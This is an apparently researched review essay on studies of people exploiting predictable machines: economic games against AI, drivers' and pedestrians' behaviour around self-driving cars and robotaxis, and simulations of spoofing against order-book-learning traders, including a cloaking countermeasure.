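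The evidence from the Trust game is strong, but the results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests of the same numbers would have just missed the usual 5 percent threshold in both games. The researchers later repeated the Trust game and Chicken with an AI that they described differently. The result held for 422 new players of the Trust game, but in Chicken, with 214 new players, more people cooperated than before. The researchers put this down partly to the pandemic, which may have made people more careful and cooperative in general. Chicken most resembles a standoff between a pedestrian and a car, so the evidence that people treat machines worse than other people is weak for that situation. But a driver who sees a robotaxi stopping is more like the responder in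 the Trust game, because the car has already made its move.

Some people would say that exploiting a program hurts nobody because it has no use for money, and Karpus and colleagues mention that exploiting a non-sentient AI may often be rational. In the repeated experiments, they told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and those in the Trust game still exploited it. Exploiting an AI could also harm a particular person, such as a passenger made late for work, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test such a case.

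### Japan and the United States

Jurgis Karpus and a partly different team then ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in Japan, with the same instructions in translation. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 Japanese participants with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the Trust game, Japanese responders cooperated with an AI 56 percent of the time and with a person 66 percent of the time, compared with 34 and 75 percent for Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with an AI (41 percent) as with a person (42 percent).

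The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that exploitation of this kind is absent in Japan. When the researchers pooled the relevant choices from both games, 61 percent of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69 percent with a person. This difference could be due to chance, but the study had only a 23 percent probability of detecting a real difference of that size. The data do support a smaller gap in Japan than in the United States, but the evidence for this comes from the Trust game, as the countries didn't differ significantly in the prisoner's dilemma.

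Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, against 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5. The researchers measured guilt after the choice, so the study can't show that it made people cooperate. They speculate that people in Japan may be more inclined to see robots as having feelings, or to think of the human behind the machine.

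### When people meet the same partner again

These games last one round, so nobody can build a reputation or take revenge. A commuter who meets the same fleet every morning is in a situation closer to a repeated game.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) tested one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory in Spain. When people played once, they cooperated with an artificial agent as often as with a person, which contradicts the American result. When they played for a known number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person, and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate, even though it was acting for another human.

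In another recent set of experiments, people cooperated less with an AI because they distrusted it. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes five games in which ChatGPT made decisions for another player. Participants who knew this expected ChatGPT to be selfish and protected themselves by offering less, which left both sides with less money. This distrust needs the opposite remedy from exploitation. Making a machine more reliable will help if people expect it to betray them, but not if they take advantage of its reliability.

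In other experiments, people often cooperated with machines. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60 to 80 percent of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and chatted with it between rounds, and cooperation was high. The partners in both studies could communicate, which may be the reason. People may find it harder to cheat a partner that has just made them a promise, or they may better understand how it will respond if they cheat. Cooper's car could only honk, and most self-driving cars can't communicate much more than that.

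### A fake self-driving car on a Dutch road

Games can measure whether people are willing to take advantage of a machine, but not how closely they would pull out in front of one. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a quiet three-kilometer road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. The 18 participants were all men, mostly with a background in science or technology. They drove their own cars and met a Toyota Prius that sometimes had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". The same professional driver always drove the Prius. When it was disguised as a self-driving car, he held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible.

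Each participant did ten runs, six of them with the supposed self-driving car. In each run, the participant first sat in a parking lot with one hand raised while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand to mark the last moment at which he would still have pulled out in front of it. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometer and overtook it when it slowed down.

The participants indicated significantly smaller gaps when they thought the car was driving itself. The car behaved the same way in both roles, so the difference must come from what the participants believed about it. They didn't follow it more closely, and most measures of their overtaking didn't change either. Soni and colleagues noticed that the effects appeared only when the participant ended up in front of the Prius, where the car behind has to keep a safe distance. Drivers who follow or pass another car have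 to keep a safe distance themselves, and they apparently saw no reason to take more risk.

Before the last three runs with the supposed self-driving car, 17 of the 18 participants read a short text about it; a technical problem kept the other from getting one. Nine read that the car drove very safely and could predict what other road users would do, and eight read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings. The favorable text seems to have made people bolder. Their average gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a reduction of about 14 meters at 40 km/h, and after overtaking they moved back into the lane with 1.3 seconds to spare instead of 1.7. The unfavorable text had no significant effect. Several participants said they weren't worried because a driver in the car could take over.

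The effect of the favorable text is less certain than it looks. The people who read it started with much larger gaps than the others, so their gaps could shrink more. Even afterwards, their gaps were larger than those of the people who had read the warning (7.6 seconds against 6.5). The text also came late in the session, when some drivers were already leaving smaller gaps with each run. With eight or nine people in each group, these explanations are hard to separate.

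Participants also faced less danger than they would in ordinary driving. For safety reasons, they only signaled when they would pull out, without doing it. The overtaking was real, but it took place on a clear, sunny day with traffic of about 30 vehicles an hour. A few runs in one session also can't show what drivers do after a year of meeting such cars every day, which Soni and colleagues consider the more important question.

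### Cautious and aggressive cars in simulators

The Prius in the Dutch test always drove the same way, so the test shows the effect of the label, not of a cautious driving style. Researchers usually study driving styles in simulators, where a car can drive aggressively without endangering anybody.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, put drivers in situations modeled on game theory and varied how the automated car drove. Drivers were more likely to exploit conservative cars, as the crosswalk model would predict. When the two vehicles were traveling in parallel, drivers reacted more passively to an aggressive automated car, but their maneuvers were riskier, with less time before a potential collision and sharper sideways movements. Aggressive human drivers also cooperated less.

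*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) found a similar difference between drivers. Its 36 participants drove among defensive automated cars that made up between 0 and 75 percent of the traffic. As that share rose, aggressive drivers took more advantage of the cars both when turning left and when changing lanes. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers didn't change their behavior. The groups were small, but if the pattern holds, the people exploiting cautious robotaxis in a city would mostly be those who already drive aggressively.

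In the largest of these studies, Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) had 160 people drive on a simulated highway and measured how closely they followed the car ahead. When half of the other vehicles were automated, drivers shortened their following time by 16.6 percent if the automated cars were cautious and by 8.6 percent if they were aggressive, compared with traffic that had no automated cars. When 75 percent were automated, the reductions were 17.3 and 13.2 percent, but at 25 percent the reduction was slightly larger with the aggressive cars. It would be a stretch to call this exploitation, because drivers gain little by following closely. Their speed relative to the car ahead also became steadier, whatever the style of the automated cars, so they may just have found the traffic easier to predict.

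A simulator can't reproduce the fear of a crash, so people may be bolder there than in their own cars, but it can show how their behavior changes with experience. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) studied this with automated cars designed to make human drivers slow down or yield. The cars succeeded at first, but over repeated encounters, online participants passed the car more and more often instead of yielding (p < 0.001), and people in a driving simulator learned to anticipate and avoid it. Participants had first practiced without automated cars until they drove at an expert level, so the change wasn't just due to getting used to the controls. A car that influences people by surprising them can apparently lose that advantage once they have met it often enough.

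## What drivers say and do around self-driving cars

In games and simulators, many people take advantage of a machine that gives way. To find out whether this also happens in ordinary traffic, researchers have asked drivers about their intentions, interviewed people who share the streets with robotaxis, and measured how other cars move around a self-driving one. Some of the surveys offer clearer support than the road measurements for the idea that drivers bully self-driving cars.

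### What drivers say they would do

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers, about half in China and half in South Korea. Each driver rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to behave aggressively in each of eleven ways toward either human drivers or automated cars. Nobody was asked about both, so participants couldn't see that the researchers were comparing the two. The drivers asked about automated cars reported a greater intention to bully.

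"Bullying" has a broad meaning in this survey. Peng Liu, who led it, defines the term in a set of lecture slides, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022), as any improper or violent behavior intended to cause damage or to impede another vehicle. One question is how likely the driver is to pass on the right, which is bad manners, when a slow car is ahead in the middle lane. Passing this way doesn't require the slow car to yield or do anything else. So at least part of the questionnaire measures how rude people are willing to be to automated cars, not whether they would count on the cars' caution.

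Men, younger drivers and Chinese participants reported a greater intention to drive aggressively than women, older drivers and Korean participants. Drivers' attitudes toward automated cars were only weakly related to their intention to bully them. The correlation was −0.087, so attitude accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Getting people to like the cars probably wouldn't make people much more considerate toward them.

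When Liu and a colleague asked about good manners instead, drivers intended to be about as polite to an automated car as to an ordinary one. They described nine situations, such as having a car ahead in the same lane, and asked how likely drivers were to keep their distance. In a second experiment, they asked about the impolite choices in the same situations and again found no difference. Liu suggests that people may apply their usual manners to automated cars during ordinary driving, and treat them worse only when the situation involves something aggressive or annoying. Another possibility is that participants hardly noticed which kind of car the question mentioned.

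European drivers weren't especially eager to exploit the cars either. For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a study by the London School of Economics and the tire maker Goodyear, Tennant, Howard and colleagues held six focus groups with 48 people in four countries. One British participant said that because the cars are going to stop, "you're going to mug them right off" and nip round them. The groups were also hopeful at times. A British participant predicted that "we'll be overwhelmed by niceness," and some people imagined human drivers being nice in return.

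*Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reports the same project's survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries. Drivers imagined being stuck behind a truck parked in one lane of a two-lane road while an automated car came the other way. Few thought it would be easier to get around the truck than if a human were driving the oncoming car. When the automated car was the one stuck behind the truck, a clear majority said they would treat it like any other car.

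The exceptions were mostly combative drivers. The researchers scored people on how sociable their driving was, with questions such as whether they force their way into a merging queue. The least sociable drivers were more likely to say that they wouldn't help an automated car and that they expected an easier time getting past one. They also tended to be more enthusiastic about the cars. About a quarter of all respondents admitted to forcing their way into queues at least sometimes, and 64 percent of these were in the more welcoming half of the sample. Some people may welcome self-driving cars because they expect to take advantage of them.

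These surveys took place in 2016, when hardly anyone had encountered a self-driving car. As with Liu's, people may just be less embarrassed to admit that they would be rude to a machine than to a person, which could by itself produce a difference in stated intentions.

In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* (2022), Liu, Zhai and Li showed 956 people a video, filmed from inside a car, in which the car ahead brakes suddenly and keeps braking. They told half of the viewers that the filming car was automated and half that a human was driving it. When the questions named the victim, viewers found the braking more acceptable, less risky, less upsetting and less immoral if the victim was an automated car. When the questions asked only about the front car's behavior, the two groups gave similar answers, even though each had been told whether the filming car was automated. So people seem to excuse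 aggression toward a machine only when something reminds them that the victim is a machine. On the road, a spinning sensor on the roof might be enough of a reminder. The driver in the video gains nothing by braking, though, so the study is about spite more than exploitation.

### Why a driver would go first

A survey in the Chinese city of Changsha is closer to the situation at Riley Rojas's stop sign. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, asked 407 drivers to imagine approaching an intersection without traffic lights at 40 km/h while an automated car comes from the right. Chinese traffic rules give priority to the car on the right, so the researchers counted going first as bullying. They studied why people would do it using a standard psychological theory, in which a person's intention to do something depends on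 their attitude to it, whether they think others would approve, and how confident they are that they can do it.

In their model, a driver who scores one standard deviation higher on social approval scores 0.66 standard deviations higher on the intention to go first, if the other factors stay the same. The corresponding figures are 0.16 for confidence and −0.12 for attitude, which here meant worrying about a collision. Wang and colleagues conclude that people bully automated cars because they think it is socially acceptable, not because they are angry.

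The questions behind these numbers don't support that conclusion very well. The researchers measured social approval by asking whether the driver would go first if a passenger asked for it, and whether the driver would go first over a passenger's objections. Someone who always goes first would say yes to both, whatever the passengers think, and saying yes to the second means ignoring social pressure. The measure therefore overlaps with the intention it is supposed to explain, so a high coefficient is unsurprising.

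Two other results seem more useful. Only 28.8 percent of the drivers, a young, well-educated sample surveyed in late 2023, agreed that the automated car would take evasive action if they went first. Exploitation depends on this belief. In one version of the survey, the automated car sent the driver a message asking to go first, which lowered the intention to cut ahead (coefficient −0.25).

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average intention in each age group was between 2.4 and 2.8, so drivers leaned slightly toward yielding. The survey had no version with a human driver coming from the right, so it can't show whether people would have yielded more to a person. Almost 80 percent of the participants were between 18 and 30, and only about 20 people were over 40, so the evidence that older drivers are less inclined to bully is rather weak.

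### People who live with robotaxis

Most people in these surveys were imagining self-driving cars they had never come across. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate, and excluded anyone who never came across them. Most participants who walked or drove encountered the cars at least once a week.

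Extra caution was the reaction that the most people mentioned:

| Reaction | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waiting to let the car pass | 17 |
| Waving or staring at it | 16 |
| Slowing down to keep a greater distance | 15 |
| Speeding up to overtake it | 10 |
| Taking advantage of it | 10 |

People took advantage of the cars in ways that included cutting them off, taking their right of way and stepping out in front of them. "It is very easy to cut them off," said one participant, who looks for a robotaxi when merging because it will let them in. This person also rode in the cars regularly and had noticed that they stop even when the passenger would rather they didn't. Other participants who trusted the cars gave similar reasons, including one who had learned from experience that a robotaxi "always slows down the same way" when someone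 crosses the street.

Others simply enjoyed making the cars react. One participant liked stepping off the curb at the last second to make a car stop. A cyclist rode slower and slower in front of cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company, to see what would happen, until the car behind came to a complete stop. These people rely on the car's caution just as Rojas does, but they do it for amusement, so a design that only removed the practical benefit of bullying wouldn't discourage them.

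The table counts the participants who brought up each topic in answer to open questions, so its numbers aren't rates. A person who often cuts off robotaxis but didn't think to say so doesn't appear, and one person can appear in several rows. Some people probably also kept quiet about bad driving. Seven participants came from an online forum for self-driving car enthusiasts, and most of the others from a recruitment agency. Among those who gave their education, 82 percent had a university degree. The interviews do show that both exploitation and extra caution occur in the same cities, among people with plenty of experience of the cars.

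Nordhoff's participants also suggest a motive that the crosswalk model leaves out. Seventeen of them talked about frustration or anger, such as when a robotaxi hesitated at an intersection or got stuck. One driver, who admitted to always going five miles an hour over the limit, was annoyed at being behind such a slow car. According to Liu, 622 people in another survey reported more anger at an automated car than at a human driver who did the same annoying thing. A driver who swerves around a robotaxi in irritation may look the same as one who is counting on it to brake. But ten of Nordhoff's participants said the cars made them less angry, because there is nobody inside to be angry at.

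News reports of people taking advantage of robotaxis are harder to weigh. The InsideEVs headline about Rojas says that it's "not just her," but the article doesn't mention anyone else who cuts the cars off. It quotes passengers who find Waymos cautious, and Austin residents who complain that the cars have become more aggressive and run stop signs. Rojas's account is probably honest, since she has no obvious reason to make it up. But videos about cutting off a robotaxi get more attention than videos about waiting for one, so we can't judge how common the behavior is from the number of such stories.

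### Pedestrians and cyclists

Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would cross freely once they knew that a self-driving car would stop. Nordhoff and colleagues found that many people who meet the cars every week don't know or don't believe that they will stop. Nineteen participants said they trusted the cars to recognize them and respond safely, and nineteen expressed distrust, though some may have done both. One person, crossing a street at night as a driverless car approached, stopped and waited because "I don't want to get hit by a car." Another would rather let the car go than cross in front of it. Pedestrians often look for eye contact with the driver before they step out, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty.

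Nordhoff and colleagues review earlier research on pedestrians, which found mixed results. In some experiments, people accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, while in others they waited until the car had stopped or behaved as they did with any other car. Much of this work used simulators or virtual reality.

Cyclists seem to be just as divided. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), people cycled past an automated vehicle in a controlled setting. Some felt safer because the vehicle was predictable, and others became more careful because it was unfamiliar or had nobody at the wheel. Many noticed nothing special and treated it like a regular car.

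At least some pedestrians respond to the incentive as the crosswalk model predicts. But these interviews, held before the spring of 2024, show that not everyone learns the car's rule from repeated encounters alone. Someone who always waits for the robotaxi to go first never finds out that it would have stopped. Pedestrians have to take a chance or ride in the cars to learn how they behave, and cautious people take fewer chances. Counting how often people step out in front of real robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crosswalks would test the prediction much better than interviewing them.

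### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues measured the gaps drivers accept when they cut in, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic scenes that Waymo's cars recorded in US cities. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds and contains the position of every vehicle the sensors tracked, recorded ten times a second. The researchers kept 25,906 scenes in which the Waymo was moving at a reasonable speed, and wrote a program to find cut-ins. The program counted a cut-in when a car moved over from the next lane, ended up ahead of another vehicle, and was within 25 meters of it when it crossed into the lane. The accepted gap is the distance at that moment between the rear bumper of the car moving in and the front bumper of the vehicle behind it.

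The program found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. There are more of the second kind largely because a scene has one Waymo and many other cars, so these totals don't show whether drivers cut in front of a Waymo more often. The study compares how closely they did it:

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
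| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

So the typical driver left the Waymo two meters less. With this many cut-ins, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.76 × 10⁻⁸), but it is small compared with how much gaps vary from driver to driver. The two averages are about a fifth of a standard deviation apart (standardized effect size 0.22). If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57 percent of the time.

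Cut-ins that left a gap of less than 5 meters, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of human drivers. Overall, 68.0 percent of the gaps in front of the Waymo were under 10 meters, compared with 51.8 percent for human drivers, but the whole difference comes from gaps between 5 and 10 meters. If bold drivers thought they could do anything to the Waymo, there should also be more gaps under 5 meters. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking keeps gaps from getting that small.

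Speed could explain some of the difference, because the cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened mostly at highway speeds, while those in front of human drivers happened over a wider range of city driving. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was 7.51 meters for the 291 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 9.25 meters for the 1,007 in front of human drivers, so speed alone doesn't account for the result. But this comparison doesn't control for traffic density or road type. The Waymo also keeps a larger distance from the car ahead than most people do, which makes room for cut-ins that wouldn't be possible elsewhere.

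It is also unclear that the drivers were relying on the Waymo to yield. The median car cutting in front of a Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, while the median car cutting in front of a human driver was going 3.8 km/h faster. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign of exploitation, because the driver seems to expect the Waymo to make room. But a car that is ahead and going faster pulls away. At 6.9 km/h, it gains two meters in about a second, which is the whole difference between the two median distances. Only 61 of the 706 cars were going slower than the Waymo when they moved in. The pattern looks a lot like ordinary overtaking of a car that sticks to the speed limit.

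The paper does replay one cut-in that fits the idea of bullying. A driver going slower than the Waymo moves in 7.6 meters ahead of it and then brakes. The gap shrinks to 5 meters, and at the worst moment the cars are 1.1 seconds from a collision. The Waymo slows down and restores a safe distance within three seconds. The paper calls this case representative, but the Waymo was going faster than the car entering its lane in only a small minority of cut-ins. On average, the effect on the Waymo was modest. In the two seconds after a typical cut-in, it slowed by 2.4 km/h, while human drivers slowed by 1.4 km/h.

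Some of the measurements are odd, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation between the two vehicles during the lane change. This can't be larger than the gap when the car entered the lane, yet the median minimum is 12.10 meters for the Waymo and 13.21 for human drivers, well above the median gaps. The excess is roughly the length of a car, so the program may have measured between the vehicles' centers. If the minimum distances are right in relative terms, the Waymo had about one meter less room than human drivers, not two. The median lane change also took only 0.6 seconds, which is very quick even for the second half of a lane change and barely above the program's lower limit of 0.5.

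### Exploiting the car or trusting it

Drivers may be trusting the Waymo's braking rather than exploiting the car, and research on following distance offers some support for this. As Alhuraish and colleagues report, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in other Waymo recordings that people follow an automated car at a shorter time gap than they follow a human driver, though their driving was also more uneven. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) also measured shorter following distances behind an automated test car. A driver who follows a Waymo more closely gains nothing at its expense. If people shorten their distance both where they gain from it and where they don't, a general feeling of safety is a better explanation than a plan to take advantage.

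Drivers may have less reason to feel safe behind a self-driving car than in front of it. Liu cites figures showing that more than 60 percent of crashes involving automated cars were rear-end collisions, while 14 percent of conventional cars in crashes had been hit from behind. The figures come from different studies, which may count minor bumps differently. Liu thinks the automated cars probably did things the drivers behind them didn't expect. If a car always brakes for hazards, a person who causes one can predict that it will brake, but the driver behind may not have seen the hazard.

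The drivers' motive may not matter much to engineers. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that a self-driving car on the highway allow for about two meters less space than models of human traffic predict. The motive does matter in deciding whether people need deterring, because threatening punishment would not help with drivers who simply feel safe.

The recordings are also fairly old. The paper that introduced the dataset dates from 2021, when far fewer people had encountered a Waymo and the cars drove less assertively than they do now.

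### A marked car on Maryland highways

An experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, found no such effect. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes how drivers in Maryland reacted to a car that looked self-driving. The researchers collected the data in 2019, but the report came out only in June 2026.

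The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which steers and controls the speed on highways while the driver watches the road. On some trips it looked ordinary. On others it had a pod on the roof, "self-driving" written on its sides and rear, and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF." The researchers also varied the driving style. On half of the trips, the driver used Super Cruise, kept to the speed limit and held their hands out of sight. On the other half, the driver steered with visible hands, kept up with traffic but went no more than five miles an hour over the limit, and let the speed vary a little. There were eight trips for each of the six combinations of appearance and driving style.

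A researcher in the back seat of the Cadillac watched 3,758 drivers pass in the next lane, while radar and a camera system recorded the vehicles ahead and behind. The researchers defined a cut-in as a car entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the Cadillac, and tailgating as following it less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds.

| | No signs | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---|---|
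| Passing drivers who stared for over 2 seconds | 35 of 1,200 (3%) | 758 of 2,558 (30%) |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 128 of 2,686 (4.8%) |
| Cars entering the lane that cut in closely | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 117 of 869 (13.5%) |
| Following cars that tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 177 of 1,448 (12.2%) |

The signs made people stare, and some took photos. Drivers spent about a second longer passing the marked car, probably because they were looking at it. More of them moved away from it, which fits the caution Nordhoff's participants described. The differences in cut-ins and tailgating were small and could be due to chance. The observer in the back seat knew which signs the car was showing, which may have affected the count of stares, but instruments detected the cut-ins and tailgating.

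Drivers tailgated the car less when the sign read "Automation ON" (about 10 percent) than when it read "Automation OFF" (about 14 percent). The car looked almost the same both times, so Jenness and colleagues argue that people were responding to the sign's meaning, not just to a strange-looking vehicle. That seems plausible, but they ran many comparisons, and one with a p-value of 0.022 could easily turn up by chance.

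### Why the two road studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, which is part of the answer. The Maryland result is compatible with a modest increase in cut-ins. Based on the counts in the table, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the signs runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points in close cut-ins to an increase of about 5 points, which would be a relative increase of almost half.

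The studies also measured different things. Alhuraish and colleagues compared typical gaps, while Jenness and colleagues counted how many gaps fell below a fixed limit. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 16 meters in 0.6 seconds, so a two-meter change in the gap is less than a tenth of a second. If every driver in Maryland had left the marked car two meters less space, only those already close to the limit would have crossed it, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the Waymo data.

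Familiarity probably matters as well. No company was testing self-driving cars around Washington in 2019, and Jenness and colleagues think the vast majority of the drivers had never come across one. Drivers near a Waymo in San Francisco or Phoenix could have had months of practice. Chris Tennant, who led the focus group study, expects people's behavior around the cars to develop with exposure, according to Goodyear's *Will Self-Driving Cars Be Bullied*. The Star reports that Waymo has spread to 15 cities, so many more drivers are now getting that exposure. But experience could also make people calmer without making them want to exploit the cars, and one of Nordhoff's participants compared a robotaxi to "a regular driver."

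Being labeled as self-driving is also different from driving like a self-driving car. The Cadillac was labeled as self-driving, but its driving did little to show it. Super Cruise kept the lane and the speed steady, and in the other trips a person drove normally. A Waymo leaves a long gap ahead and slows down when someone takes it, so a driver can respond to that behavior without noticing the sensors. In the Dutch test with the disguised Prius, the label alone made people accept smaller gaps. However, those participants had been sitting in a parking lot thinking about that particular car and knew they were part of a study, while the Maryland drivers were just on their way somewhere.

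Finally, drivers had little to gain from exploiting the Cadillac. It drove mostly in the right lane of a highway, outside rush hour, where other drivers could simply pass it. Squeezing into a small gap saves time only when the alternative is waiting, for example in a merging queue or at a four-way stop. The report notes that self-driving cars have since spread mainly in cities, and that drivers there might behave differently.

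## Predictable traders in simulated and real markets

It is hard to measure what a driver gains by cutting in front of a self-driving car. Gains in financial markets are easier to measure because they are in money and exchanges record every order. The records don't show why traders placed their orders, though. In simulations, researchers know the reasons because they decide what each trader is trying to do, but the results are only as realistic as the simulated traders.

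### A simulated market with a spoofer

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market in which some traders learn from the order book and others ignore it. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended it in a longer paper with the same main title. In both papers, 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security, whose underlying value changes at random but tends to return to an average. Traders arrive at random times, get an imprecise estimate of the value and place an order for one unit.

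Traders who ignore the order book start from their own estimate and leave themselves a random profit margin, so false orders can't mislead them directly. Traders who learn from the book use recent orders to estimate the chance that someone will accept a given price. For a buyer thinking of offering a price P, the estimate is

A / (A + R)

where A is the number of recent orders that suggest P is high enough, such as lower buy orders that found a seller, and R is the number of buy orders at P or higher that nobody accepted. The buyer then picks the price with the highest expected profit.

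A made-up example shows how false orders can change that choice. A unit is worth 110 to the buyer. At a price of 100, A is 6 and R is 2, so the chance is 75 percent and the expected profit is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. At 103, the chance is 90 percent but the profit is only 7, so the expected profit is 6.3. The buyer therefore offers 100. Now a spoofer adds four buy orders at 100 that nobody accepts. R rises to 6, the estimated chance falls to 50 percent, and the expected profit at 100 falls to 5. The expected profit at 103 is still 6.3, so the buyer now offers 103.

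The researchers ran each simulation twice, once with a spoofer and once without. Traders arrived at the same moments with the same estimates in both runs, so any difference came from the false orders, a comparison that is impossible in a real market. After the spoofing began, prices rose in every setting where some traders learned from the order book, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. Where most traders were learners, the effect tended to keep growing, because they took each other's higher offers as evidence for the higher price. Where most traders ignored the book, their orders pulled the price back.

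With 65 traders, this cost the learners a combined 238 units on average, while those who ignored the book gained 40. With 28 traders, the learners lost 184 and the others gained 19. These losses are fairly small compared with the most that the traders could gain by trading with each other, which is about 43,500 units for 65 traders and about 18,400 for 28.

The spoofer gained little in the early tests. A trader who bought one unit, spoofed and then sold it made a profit of 50.5 in the larger market, compared with 46.3 without spoofing. Later tests let the spoofer buy and sell more than one unit. In a moderately volatile market, the totals that Wang and colleagues report imply that spoofing raised the spoofer's profit from about 240 to about 420, while the other traders lost more than 300. Spoofing therefore made the market as a whole worse off, presumably because distorted prices prevented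 some trades that would have benefited both sides.

### Whether learning from the book still pays

If spoofing hurts traders who learn from the order book, they could protect themselves by ignoring the book. To find out whether they would, the researchers let traders choose among seven strategies that ignore the book and four that learn from it, then searched for equilibria.

Without a spoofer, learners made up between 32 and 95 percent of the 65 traders, depending on how volatile the market was and how good the traders' own information was. With a spoofer, their share usually fell, but in most settings some remained. In one moderately volatile market, their share fell from 57 percent to 41 percent in one of the two equilibria the search found and 50 percent in the other.

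Traders keep learning from the order book because they gain more from it than they lose to spoofing. In the same market, the 65 traders gained 42,804 units in total without spoofing and about 42,650 with it. When they could not learn from the book, they gained 40,444. Spoofing reduced their gains by less than half a percent, while losing the option to learn from the book reduced them by more than 5 percent. So following a rule that others exploit can be the right decision, and an owner who keeps running an exploitable program may fully understand the problem.

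This doesn't hold everywhere. In two highly volatile markets with 65 traders, the search found equilibria with spoofing in which nobody learned from the order book, and total gains were 5 to 7 percent lower than without a spoofer. Most of the damage came from traders ignoring useful information, not from what the spoofer took from them. In two markets where traders had very poor information of their own, everyone was slightly better off when traders ignored the book.

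Some of the assumptions make spoofing easier than it is in reality. The simulated spoofer always cancels its false orders before anyone accepts them, and there are no regulators to fine it. The learners are also at a disadvantage, because they can't tell that anything is wrong and have only four ways of learning. When Wang and colleagues let them disregard orders at a price where false ones were likely, spoofing no longer reduced traders' total gains significantly. Learners who did this lost little in markets without spoofing, as long as they kept using the best buy and sell prices. Real trading firms probably have filters of this kind, so the original simulations may overstate how easily a spoofer can fool them.

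Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* that spoofing earned much less and did less harm to other traders when it was easy to buy and sell. This fits the larger price rise with 28 traders and the case of the Norwegian day traders, who dealt in thinly traded shares.

### Hiding part of the order book

Individual spoofers are hard to catch because honest traders also cancel orders often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, cite a finding that traders cancel 95 percent of the limit orders on Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, and that the median order lasts less than a second. They proposed that the exchange hide the best few prices on each side of the order book from everyone. Spoofers would then have to place visible false orders further from the current price, where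 they have less effect, and would find it harder to tell how close those orders were to being accepted.

The test used 64 traders and one more who could choose whether to spoof. The table gives the 64 traders' total gains in equilibrium, from the 2021 paper, with how often the extra trader chose to spoof in brackets. Some markets had more than one equilibrium.

| Market | Whole book visible | Best price hidden | Two best prices hidden | Four best prices hidden |
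|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 41,793 (always) | 41,948 (never) | 41,894 (never) | 41,664 (8%) or 41,672 (never) |
| Moderately volatile | 41,753 or 41,777 (always) | 41,934 to 42,033 (never) or 41,890 (71%) | 41,823 (90%) | 41,769 (62%) or 38,917 (never) |
| Highly volatile | 41,710 (always) | 41,593 (never) or 41,192 (always) | 41,211 (always) | 39,680 (never) |

In the calm market, hiding the best price stopped the spoofing completely. The other traders recovered only about a third of their losses from spoofing, because hiding the price also deprived them of information. In the moderately volatile market, hiding one price also helped, and in three of the four equilibria it ended the spoofing.

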